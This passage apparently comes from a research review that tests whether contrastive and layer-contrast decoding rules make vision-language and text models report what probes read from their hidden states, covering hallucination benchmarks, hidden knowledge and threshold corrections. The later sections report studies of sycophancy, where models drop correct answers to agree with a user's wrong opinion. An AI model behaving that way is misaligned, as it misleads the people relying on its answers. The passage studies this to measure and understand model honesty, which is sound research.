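For visual contrastive decoding, the 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.55, so its shift may contain no information about which "Yes" answers are false. The method also pushes nearly all of the false "Yes" answers in the wrong direction.

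The other two rules rank the answers better than chance, but a ranking doesn't measure the direction or size of the shift. Self-introspective decoding, whose amateur keeps only the image tokens that get the least attention, scores 0.691 because it pushes correct answers towards "Yes" harder than false ones, but it still pushes both towards "Yes". The average shift would raise a false answer's margin from 3.16, the median among these answers, to about 4.8. Instruction contrastive decoding, which gives the amateur a misleading prompt, pushes false answers towards "No" by an average of only 0.17, and a shift that small can change only answers that were almost tied.

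Bendre and colleagues argue that the methods fail because subtraction cancels the signals that both runs share. A probe could still detect the object's presence from each amateur, with an AUC of 0.940 for the misleading prompt, 0.777 for the noisy picture and 0.799 for the low-attention tokens. Cancellation explains the failure of instruction contrastive decoding well, because its amateur receives the original picture. It is a less convincing explanation for the other two methods, because their amateurs had lost a fair part of the signal, and that part should have survived the subtraction. Perhaps much of the information that the probe detects in the hidden state never reaches the logits for "Yes" and "No".

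### Could the test have missed something?

A selectivity near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too crude. To check, Bendre and colleagues built an oracle shift from the presence probe. If $p$ is the probe's probability that the object is present, the oracle adds $-(1-p)$ to the margin, so it pushes hardest against "Yes" when the object is probably absent. The test gave this oracle an AUC of 0.885. They then mixed a small selective component into each rule's own shift and increased it until the test detected it. For visual contrastive decoding, a component of 0.15 was enough, while the rule's actual shifts had an average size of 3.64, about 24 times as large. For the other rules, the shifts were 9 and 18 times as large as the component needed. The test would therefore have detected a selective effect much smaller than the shifts themselves.

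The oracle's AUC of 0.885 is better evidence of what the model believes than the probe's 0.958. The probe's figure covers all the questions, including the large majority that the model answers correctly, where the probe and the answer agree. The oracle's covers only "Yes" answers, and it shows that the hidden states distinguish many of the false ones from the correct ones. But an AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the false answers the probe classified as "absent", which are the ones a more honest rule would have to change.

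A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use, but *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that LLaVA-v1.5 does use information about whether something is missing from a picture. The paper identifies neurons that respond differently to a word when the thing it names is absent. The model answered 95.2% of the "Yes" questions correctly but only 48.0% of the "No" questions. Switching off 900 of these neurons lowered accuracy on the "No" questions to 41.5%, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5%. Doing the same to 900 random neurons changed it by at most half a percentage point. The neurons that respond to absence therefore affect the answer, but not strongly enough to prevent most of the errors.

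### Replacing the shift with a constant

For their constant-shift control, Bendre and colleagues tried values between −6 and 6 in place of the contrastive adjustments.

| Decoding | POPE accuracy | With the rule's average shift on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.49% | – |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 85.04% | 84.93% |
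| Self-introspective decoding | 85.89% | 86.43% |
| Best constant, about +0.84 | 86.86% | – |

The best constant shift, which is equivalent to answering "Yes" whenever the probability of "Yes" exceeds about 30%, beat all three rules. This constant was chosen on the same questions used to score it, which slightly inflates its result. The last column avoids that problem by applying each rule's own average shift to every question, which removes only the variation between questions. Two of the three rules became more accurate with this change, so the variation had been making them less accurate.

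A constant that favours "Yes" raises accuracy because most of the model's errors on this hallucination benchmark were missed objects. Under greedy decoding, the model missed 1,047 of the 4,500 objects that were present and hallucinated 257 of the 4,500 that were absent, so missed objects made up about four-fifths of its errors. The constant recovers some of these objects and adds a smaller number of hallucinations.

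In Bendre and colleagues' results, visual contrastive decoding shifts the margin by an average of +1.23 over all the questions but about +3.6 over those the model answered "Yes", which implies an average of about −0.4 over those it answered "No". These figures don't quite support their conclusion that the method moves every margin uniformly. The same calculation for self-introspective decoding gives +3.0 and −1.0. On average, these rules push an answer further in the direction it already leaned, as one would expect if the amateur is less confident than the expert. So the adjustment depends on the question, but it mostly follows the model's answer and gives little indication of whether that answer is wrong.

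### Sampling, captions and random noise

Many published gains are measured against sampling instead of greedy decoding, and much of the gain in those comparisons comes from the plausibility constraint. Yin and colleagues give the example of a picture without a phone, where the model assigns a probability of 8.8% to "Yes" and 91.2% to "No". Ordinary sampling produces "Yes" about one time in eleven. The constraint's cut-off is 9.12% here, so it removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly.

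On the random GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy under sampling from 83.8% to 85.4%, while full visual contrastive decoding raised it to 86.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the two were almost equal, at 76.3% and 76.4%. The constraint accounts for a smaller share of the gain on the random COCO set, where it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4% and the full rule raised it to 87.8%. The model outputs "Yes" too rarely on that set, so the push towards "Yes" probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

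The choice of baseline can matter more than the contrastive rule. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), greedy decoding beat top-p sampling on POPE for all four models tested, by 5.5 points on InstructBLIP and 16.2 on MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy gain of 7.0% for the same two models when they introduced instruction contrastive decoding. A gain of that size is weak evidence for the contrastive rule unless the baseline is greedy.

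Bendre and colleagues made this comparison for captions of 500 photographs and included two newer models. The table gives CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
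| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. Both contrastive rules include the constraint, so on the two newer models the contrast undid most of the improvement the constraint gives by itself. Yin and colleagues found that adding visual contrastive decoding to greedy decoding also made captions worse, raising CHAIR-S from 21.6 to 25.4.

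The term "near-greedy" describes the constrained sampling better for yes-or-no questions than for long texts. In open-ended answers by LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the overlap in distinct tokens with the greedy answer was 34% without the constraint and 41% with it at the usual cut-off. The overlap reached 97% only when the cut-off removed every token except the top one.

In another control on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the contrastive adjustments with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. CHAIR-S was 57.2 for visual contrastive decoding and 51.4 for its matched noise. For self-introspective decoding it was 51.8, against 51.5 for the noise. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so the contrast added nothing useful that this test could detect. Noise with the constraint also did 2 points better than the constraint alone, which is hard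 to explain except by chance, so differences of that size between caption scores are weak evidence.

Their count of how often a rule raises a hallucinated object's logit is weaker evidence, because a rule can raise that logit and still make the object less likely if it raises other logits more. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, self-introspective decoding raised the logits of real objects by 1.08 on average and those of hallucinated objects by 0.43 on InternVL3, and the shifts also favored real objects on the other two models. This rule seems somewhat selective in captions, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

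### Evidence in favour of contrastive rules

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism of POPE but defend some of the rules. They replaced the yes-or-no format with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each listing one object that is in the picture and four that aren't. A general preference for "Yes" can't help here. They measured whether the contrast increased the lead of the present object over the absent ones, and tested a newer rule, AvisC, whose amateur keeps only the image tokens with unusually high attention. These are their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

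| Rule | Questions where the present object gains | Accuracy at strength 1 | Accuracy at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The visual contrastive decoding result agrees with the earlier studies. The other methods look much better, and AvisC also favoured the present object in at least 92% of questions on three further models. Instruction contrastive decoding was less reliable. On the larger InstructBLIP model, it favoured the present object in only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

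These accuracies come from sampling at a temperature of 1, so they don't answer the earlier objection that the contrast may only make the model more certain. If the amateur ranks the five objects in the same order as the expert but with smaller gaps, the contrast widens every gap. The object that is present then becomes more probable wherever the model already preferred it, and accuracy under sampling rises as it would at a lower temperature, although no greedy answer changes.

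Chen and colleagues also report that AvisC improves POPE results for both present and absent objects, which no threshold shift can do. The share of present objects that LLaVA-v1.5-7B confirmed rose from 74.4% to 76.0%, and the share of absent objects it hallucinated fell from 8.1% to 7.0%. The baseline was again sampling. Bendre and colleagues ran the same model with greedy decoding, and it confirmed 76.7% of the present objects and hallucinated 5.7% of the absent ones. The two studies may differ in prompts and code, but plain greedy decoding seems to do at least as well as AvisC.

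*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) presents a newer method whose gains on POPE and CHAIR persist under greedy decoding, which rules out less random sampling as the cause. A threshold shift could still produce the gain on POPE. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that contrastive decoding corrected more answers than it spoiled, but a well-chosen constant also does this. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections of their own on the adversarial set, three of them contrastive, and none beat the unmodified model.

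### How far the findings reach

The layer-by-layer analysis covers one model from 2023 and one benchmark. Newer models can also represent information that their answers don't reflect. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a readout from a Qwen model's representations of two objects identified the closer one in 99.0% of rendered scenes with a misleading vertical cue, while the model answered only 42.8% correctly. That leaves many wrong answers for a selective rule to correct, but the gap doesn't show whether a contrastive rule would correct them.

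The experiments also test perception, where the evidence for an object such as a chair is in the picture and researchers can weaken it in the amateur by adding noise. A fact such as the year of Neptune's discovery is stored in the model's weights, and text rules such as DoLa weaken the amateur in other ways, so a failure with noisy pictures doesn't necessarily carry over to them. DoLa shows a different bias on POPE. According to *Revisit What You See* (2025), it left LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy on random questions almost unchanged, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's from 84.1% to 81.5% and InternVL3's from 94.5% to 91.2%. A slightly larger share of "Yes" answers from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 was correct, but the published scores imply that the share of present objects they confirmed fell from 68% to 63% and from 92% to 84%, respectively. DoLa therefore seems to push these two models towards "No", the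 opposite of visual contrastive decoding's effect.

Finally, a false "Yes" about a chair is an error rather than a deception, because these tests give the model no reason to mislead anyone. A contrastive rule could correct a deceptive answer only if its amateur were more deceptive than the expert on that question, and there is no reason to expect that blurring a picture would make it so.

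## Experiments tracing a judgement from hidden states to the answer

The vision experiments found information in the hidden states that the models' answers did not reflect, but they did not show where it was lost. Experiments with text have followed judgements from the hidden states through the logits to the written answer. Whether a decoding rule could recover a judgement depends on where it is lost.

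### Three kinds of disagreement

Early reports that probes were more accurate than models' answers led some researchers to describe language models as lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined that description using two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared answers taken from the probabilities the model gave to possible replies with answers from a linear probe on its last hidden state. For GPT-J, using the probe instead of the probabilities raised accuracy from 84.1% to 88.6% on science exam questions (SciQ), from 61.8% to 62.5% on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches (BoolQ), and from 50.4% to 71.0% on true and false statements (CREAK).

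They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- Confabulation: the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- Deception: the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is confident and right. The researchers put this word in quotation marks and claim nothing about intent.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answer does better on others.

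Confident contradictions between the probe and the answer were rare except on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. A weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities reached 90.5% on SciQ, better than either alone, so the output contained some information that the probe had missed.

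These classes require different changes to the answer. In confabulation, the probe provides no better answer, so the honest correction is to hedge. When the probe is better on some questions and the output on others, moving every answer towards the probe would correct some answers and make others wrong. Only a confident contradiction between the probe and the output looks like a belief that the model fails to report.

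Even the contradictions on CREAK may have arisen simply because the model gave the same reply to nearly every statement. If about half of the statements were true, such a model would also score close to 50%. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each dataset and think a better one might have changed the CREAK results substantially. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK.

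### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues developed their threshold correction after finding an extreme case of this kind. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 of their logic questions. Half of the conclusions were valid. They made the invalid ones by changing one thing in a valid conclusion, such as by negating it or swapping two of the things it mentioned.

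The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES when the researchers reversed the order of the two options. Yet a probe trained on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance, on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone, since a negated sentence often sounds implausible by itself. The probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed. But when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles exchanged, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the hidden states did reflect some reasoning from the premises.

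Most of this judgement was still present in the logits. The margin between the YES and NO logits had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The answers did not reflect the judgement because every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded a fitted threshold of about 2.93, where YES is about 19 times as probable as NO, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%.

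Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the margins stayed in roughly the same order. The examples seem to have worked mainly by moving the threshold rather than by improving the model's reasoning.

The researchers then varied the model, the wording of the question, the answer labels and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to chance, however well the margins ranked the conclusions.

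A fixed preference for one answer is still common in newer models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was Yes and on those whose correct answer was No, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models did better than chance. The preferred answer varied between models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a general lean towards "no", even where "no" meant agreeing with the question. A correction that always subtracted from YES would make models with that lean worse.

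### Three regimes

When a model's answers contain no information about which conclusions are valid, comparing the probe with the margin can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes, each with a different implication for decoding.

| Regime | Probe | Margin | What a decoding rule can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well, but almost always on one side of zero | Correct the answers with one constant |
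| Concealed | Ranks well | Ranks near chance | Nothing useful with the margin alone; it needs a scorer that reads the hidden states |
| Absent | Ranks near chance | Ranks near chance | Nothing, because there is no judgement to recover |

The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated. Its margin kept about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance, and only the remaining gap of 0.076 counts as concealed. Larger models from the same family had little of either problem:

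| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| The same, with a fitted constant | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Restricting the choice to those two words gives 94.3% by itself, so the constant contributed nothing to the rise from 84.8% to 94.2% that Villuri and colleagues present as a success for the correction. The restriction may not have made the model more honest either. The researchers attribute the 113 replies to the model drifting from its instructions, but if some of them expressed doubt, forcing a choice would have turned that doubt into a definite YES or NO.

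A decoding rule with access to the hidden states could still correct some of the 4B model's errors. A probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 82 questions the model got wrong (63.4%). But the probe was right on 95.0% of all the questions, so it must have been wrong on about 30 that the model answered correctly. A rule that always followed the probe would therefore raise accuracy by less than two percentage points.

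Villuri and colleagues tested the absent regime with questions that list an ant's moves around a grid and propose a final position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so a position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. For two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704. The margin lacked more than half of the probe's advantage over chance on these shorter paths, so this small judgement was more concealed than miscalibrated.

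Another failure fits none of the three regimes. When the researchers asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's margin in one version had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Correcting the margin by a constant can't reverse that order, so accuracy stayed at about 50%. Reversing the margin's sign would have worked, but only if someone already knew that this prompt had caused the reversal.

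Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, offer a possible explanation. They trained probes on two models answering multiple-choice questions, then shuffled the letters attached to the options. The probes could read the position of the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could read its letter only just before the answer. A model may therefore settle on the right option and then attach the wrong letter to it. Their task differs from the logic questions, so this result doesn't establish what went wrong there.

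### Whether the repair makes the model more honest

The repair relies on the model's own margins to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones, unlike a rule that looks up stored true answers.

The published accuracies also show that the repair made the answers agree with the probe more often. The probe was right on 89.8% of the questions. Since half of the conclusions were valid, it favoured YES on at most 60.2% of the questions, so a model that always answers YES could agree with it on at most 60.2%. The corrected answers were right on 81.0%, so they and the probe were both right on at least 70.8%. The agreement $H$ between the answers and the probe therefore rose by more than ten percentage points, which makes the answers more honest under the earlier definition.

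But the model supplied only a ranking. Suppose a teacher passes every essay but ranks them reliably. Someone who knows that half of the essays deserve to fail can use the ranking to set a pass mark, but this doesn't show that the teacher thought the lower half should fail. The threshold used to correct the model's answers came from correct labels, or from knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. The probe's threshold between YES and NO was also learned from correct labels, so its agreement with the corrected answers can't show whether the model had its own threshold.

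The version that uses the median margin marks half of the conclusions as invalid regardless of how many are valid, so if 90% were valid, at least 40% of its answers would be wrong. Villuri and colleagues also tried to estimate the offset without outside information by replacing the real content with meaningless placeholders, but accuracy reached only 55.9%. Extended reasoning worked better without labels. The model answered YES 701 times and NO 495 times and was right on 90.2% of the questions, but the reasoning may have produced a new judgement.

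The offset also varies between models and prompt formats, so developers could not measure it once and remove it. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) estimated correction constants for 12 models from about 100 questions each, chosen so that every answer was correct equally often. On one set of reading questions, the correction raised the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, but it raised the instruction-tuned version by only 2.1 points. It made almost no difference to either version on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A constant applied to a different model or prompt format kept most of its benefit only about 10% of the time.

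The case that a decoding rule makes a model more honest is stronger if the model's bias is toward the word "yes" and not in its judgement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the verdict from the answer word and the order of the printed options, using 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest apparent biases were almost entirely due to surface form. Removing a preference for a word could therefore bring the answer closer to the model's verdict. The 0.6B model's corrected answers seem to reflect its ranking of the conclusions better, but there is little evidence that it had reached a verdict of NO and withheld it.

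### Answers that sampling does not reach

Some correct answers never appear among a model's replies, so moving a threshold can't select them. Gekhman and colleagues studied such cases in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right],$$

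where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. A model has hidden knowledge if a scorer that reads its hidden states achieves a clearly higher average $K$ than any scorer that uses only its output probabilities.

The researchers asked each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions. The questions covered who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which record label represented a musician. If the correct answer was missing from the 1,000 samples for a question, they added it. To keep the probe from learning only which questions were easy, they trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced.

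In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the whole answer | Probability of judging it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
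| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge, but it scores even the best answer below one half. As with the logic questions, a good ranking doesn't show that the model had reached a judgement.

The example also shows a problem for contrastive rules. If the probability of "Volvo" as a first token is about as low as its probability as a whole answer, the plausibility constraint would delete it before the contrast could help.

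Across all the questions, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best scorer based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct wording appeared at all.

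Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability reached 22.3% without access to hidden states. The comparison did not include selection by the model's own judgement of whether an answer is true, which ranked answers better than the other output-based scorers. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain required a probe. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, selection by the probe reached 32.0%, so the lack of good candidates limited accuracy more than the choice among them did.

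More computation can produce some of the missing candidates. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 1,000 questions about the same four relations, and on a second set of factual questions. The models found correct answers more often when they reasoned first, even when they were allowed up to 100 samples either way. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, raised its accuracy on the four relations from 45.7% to 55.4%. Related facts that the model recalled while reasoning helped further. A decoding rule could force a model to write such filler, but the gain would come from the extra computation rather than from a better reading of the original scores.

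### Why the two studies differ

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, whereas Gekhman and colleagues find a large amount that isn't reflected in output probabilities. The results differ partly because the two studies measure different things. $K$ compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change it. The choice of threshold therefore can't create or close the 40% gap.

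The closest equivalent in the logic experiment is the relative difference in AUC between the probe and the margin. The probe's AUC is about 9% higher for the 0.6B model and about 1% higher for the 8B model. The two experiments' results are not on the same scale, because this AUC compares conclusions across questions, but there is still a real difference between them to explain.

The 40% gap in *Inside-Out* is the probe's lead over the best output-based scorer, which also asked the model to judge a given answer, so the gap can't be explained only by writing an answer being harder than judging one. The difficulty of the questions may matter more. In the logic task, the prompt contained everything the model needed, and the 4B and 8B models were nearly always right. *Inside-Out* used questions about obscure facts, which its models got right about a fifth of the time, and compared the correct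 answers with errors that were plausible to the models themselves. The results on the ant questions fit this explanation, since more of the probe's signal was missing from the margin when the small model could only partly solve the task.

Probes may instead detect visible features of an answer. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. For the 4B model, with carefully checked labels, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which are easy to recognize.

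Other work also suggests that hidden states may add little to simpler features when predicting whether an answer is correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, and a selector that used only surface features did so for 35. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe chose correctly for 27 and the selector for 24, a difference that could be due to chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three points over features of the prompt.

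*Inside-Out* has no such baseline, so surface features could account for some of its gap. They probably matter less there, because the answers are short names rather than fragments of arguments, and because the probe chooses between answers to the same question. But a probe could still learn, for example, that specific company names are right more often than general ones.

Finally, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that knowledge which appears accessible only through hidden states may be knowledge the model would express in the right context. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably answer direct questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them.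 Reasoning let models built for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly.

The two results are therefore compatible. A constant can help when a model ranks the available answers well but favours one reply too strongly, though not when the correct answer to a question about an obscure fact never becomes a candidate.

### DoLa compared with a knowledge probe

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) directly tested whether DoLa brings a model's answers closer to a probe's. They trained a probe to pick the correct option from the hidden state and measured the agreement $H$, which is how often the model and the probe picked the same option. They also tested their own method, KAPPA, which edits the hidden states so that the part that predicts the model's answer matches the probe's scores. The table gives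 $H$ for Llama-3.1-8B, with KAPPA applied at one layer.

| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | KAPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 62.1% | 61.6% | 78.8% |
| Social bias, age | 59.2% | 60.1% | 75.0% |
| Social bias, religion | 79.1% | 76.6% | 93.6% |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 62.1% | 47.4% | 83.1% |
| Language reasoning | 73.9% | 69.6% | 86.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 53.7% | 49.7% | 73.8% |

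DoLa lowered agreement on five of the six benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered agreement on all six, though mostly by less than a point. In three more models tested on TruthfulQA, DoLa changed agreement by 0.6 points or less. These results are the clearest evidence in the text experiments that DoLa doesn't make models report what a probe reads.

KAPPA's higher agreement is less surprising, because the method uses the probe's scores to edit the hidden states. The result shows that such an edit can change the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model was withholding one. Park and colleagues also didn't test a constant correction, such as adding the same bonus to one option on every question. On the social bias questions, the right answer is "undetermined" about half of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B chose it in only 13–27% of cases. Such a bonus for "undetermined" might have closed part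 of the gap without using the hidden states.

The gap also depended on the kind of question. On MMLU's social science questions, the model and the probe already agreed 90.5% of the time for Llama and 95.9% for Qwen2.5, so a decoding rule had little to correct. These questions list the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognize it.

The predictions of earlier layers can contain information about whether an answer is right, despite DoLa's failure. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. For Llama-3-8B, always guessing the more common outcome was right 69.9% of the time. A classifier that used the raw hidden states reached 75.9%, and one that used logit-lens readings from every layer reached 78.2%. Logit-lens readings also did better than raw hidden states on the two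 other Llama models, but somewhat worse on the three models from other families. These classifiers learned from checked answers how to combine many layers, whereas DoLa subtracts one layer by a fixed formula.

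## Studies of models that say what they do not appear to believe

The 0.6B model in the logic experiment was wrong half of the time, but nobody had given it a reason to mislead. In experiments that do supply a reason, the model answers a neutral question correctly, then changes its answer when the user prefers a different one or tells it to lie. The neutral answer serves as an estimate of the model's belief that needs no probe. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against one's own answer. A decoding rule could make a sycophantic model honest only by recovering the neutral answer, which requires some trace of that answer to remain in the information the rule uses.

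### How often an opinion changes the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version, the user first claimed to believe one of the wrong options. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual rates between 46.6% and 95.1%. These figures overstate dishonesty because they include questions the models couldn't have answered anyway, and a model guessing at random would match the user a quarter of the time.

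Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, separated the questions a model got right without any suggestion from those it got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the user's wrong suggestion on 50.5% of the questions it had got right and 72.6% of those it had got wrong. When it reasoned before answering, it abandoned 25.1% of its correct answers. Asking for reasoning also lowered this rate for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 5.5% to 1.3%, but raised it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 8.1% to 17.2%.

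A model can abandon a correct answer without being dishonest, because another person's opinion is evidence. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added wrong hints to medical licensing questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15% when the hint came from a board-certified physician, but barely changed when the same hint came from a first-year medical student. A model that weighed the hint as evidence would behave in much the same way, and its new answer might be sincere. Wang and colleagues had found that claims of expertise made almost no difference. Joswin and colleagues attribute the conflict to wording, since the earlier study described levels of skill, often in an unrelated field, while theirs used recognized medical titles.

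### The layer at which the answer changes

Three studies, including the two above, used the logit lens to find the layer where the suggested answer starts to score higher than the correct one. The third, *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. It selected questions the most strictly, keeping one only if the model answered it correctly, still did so after the researchers swapped the letters or the texts of the options, and then agreed with a wrong opinion.

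| Model | Number of layers | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 19 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | – | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | – | 29 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | – | – | 18 |

The studies closely agree on which layer matters but disagree about what happens there. A rule that reads earlier layers might recover the right answer if the model already favored it in those layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Chen and colleagues found that all four options stayed near 25%, or chance, up to layer 16, whether or not the prompt included the opinion. After that, the correct answer rose in the neutral run, and the flattering answer rose in the run with the opinion. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern, although their title suggests otherwise. They report that the model never develops a strong preference for the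 correct answer when the prompt includes the opinion.

Chen and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in another to test its effect. Copying states from the neutral run into the run with the opinion began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. As a control, they stated no opinion but gave the correct answer a new letter by swapping it with another option's. Copying neutral states into this run had no effect until layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last position of the prompt several layers before any answer does, and it influences which option the later layers select. In Llama, restoring the neutral output of four attention heads cut agreement from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions.

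Wang and colleagues also patched hidden states, which reduced agreement in one direction and induced it in the other. They patched layer 32 of Llama, where they say the two runs differ most, although elsewhere they put that peak at about layer 23. Layer 32 is the last layer, and its state feeds the output head directly. Replacing that state would change the answer regardless of where the change began, so this test is weak evidence of where sycophancy arises.

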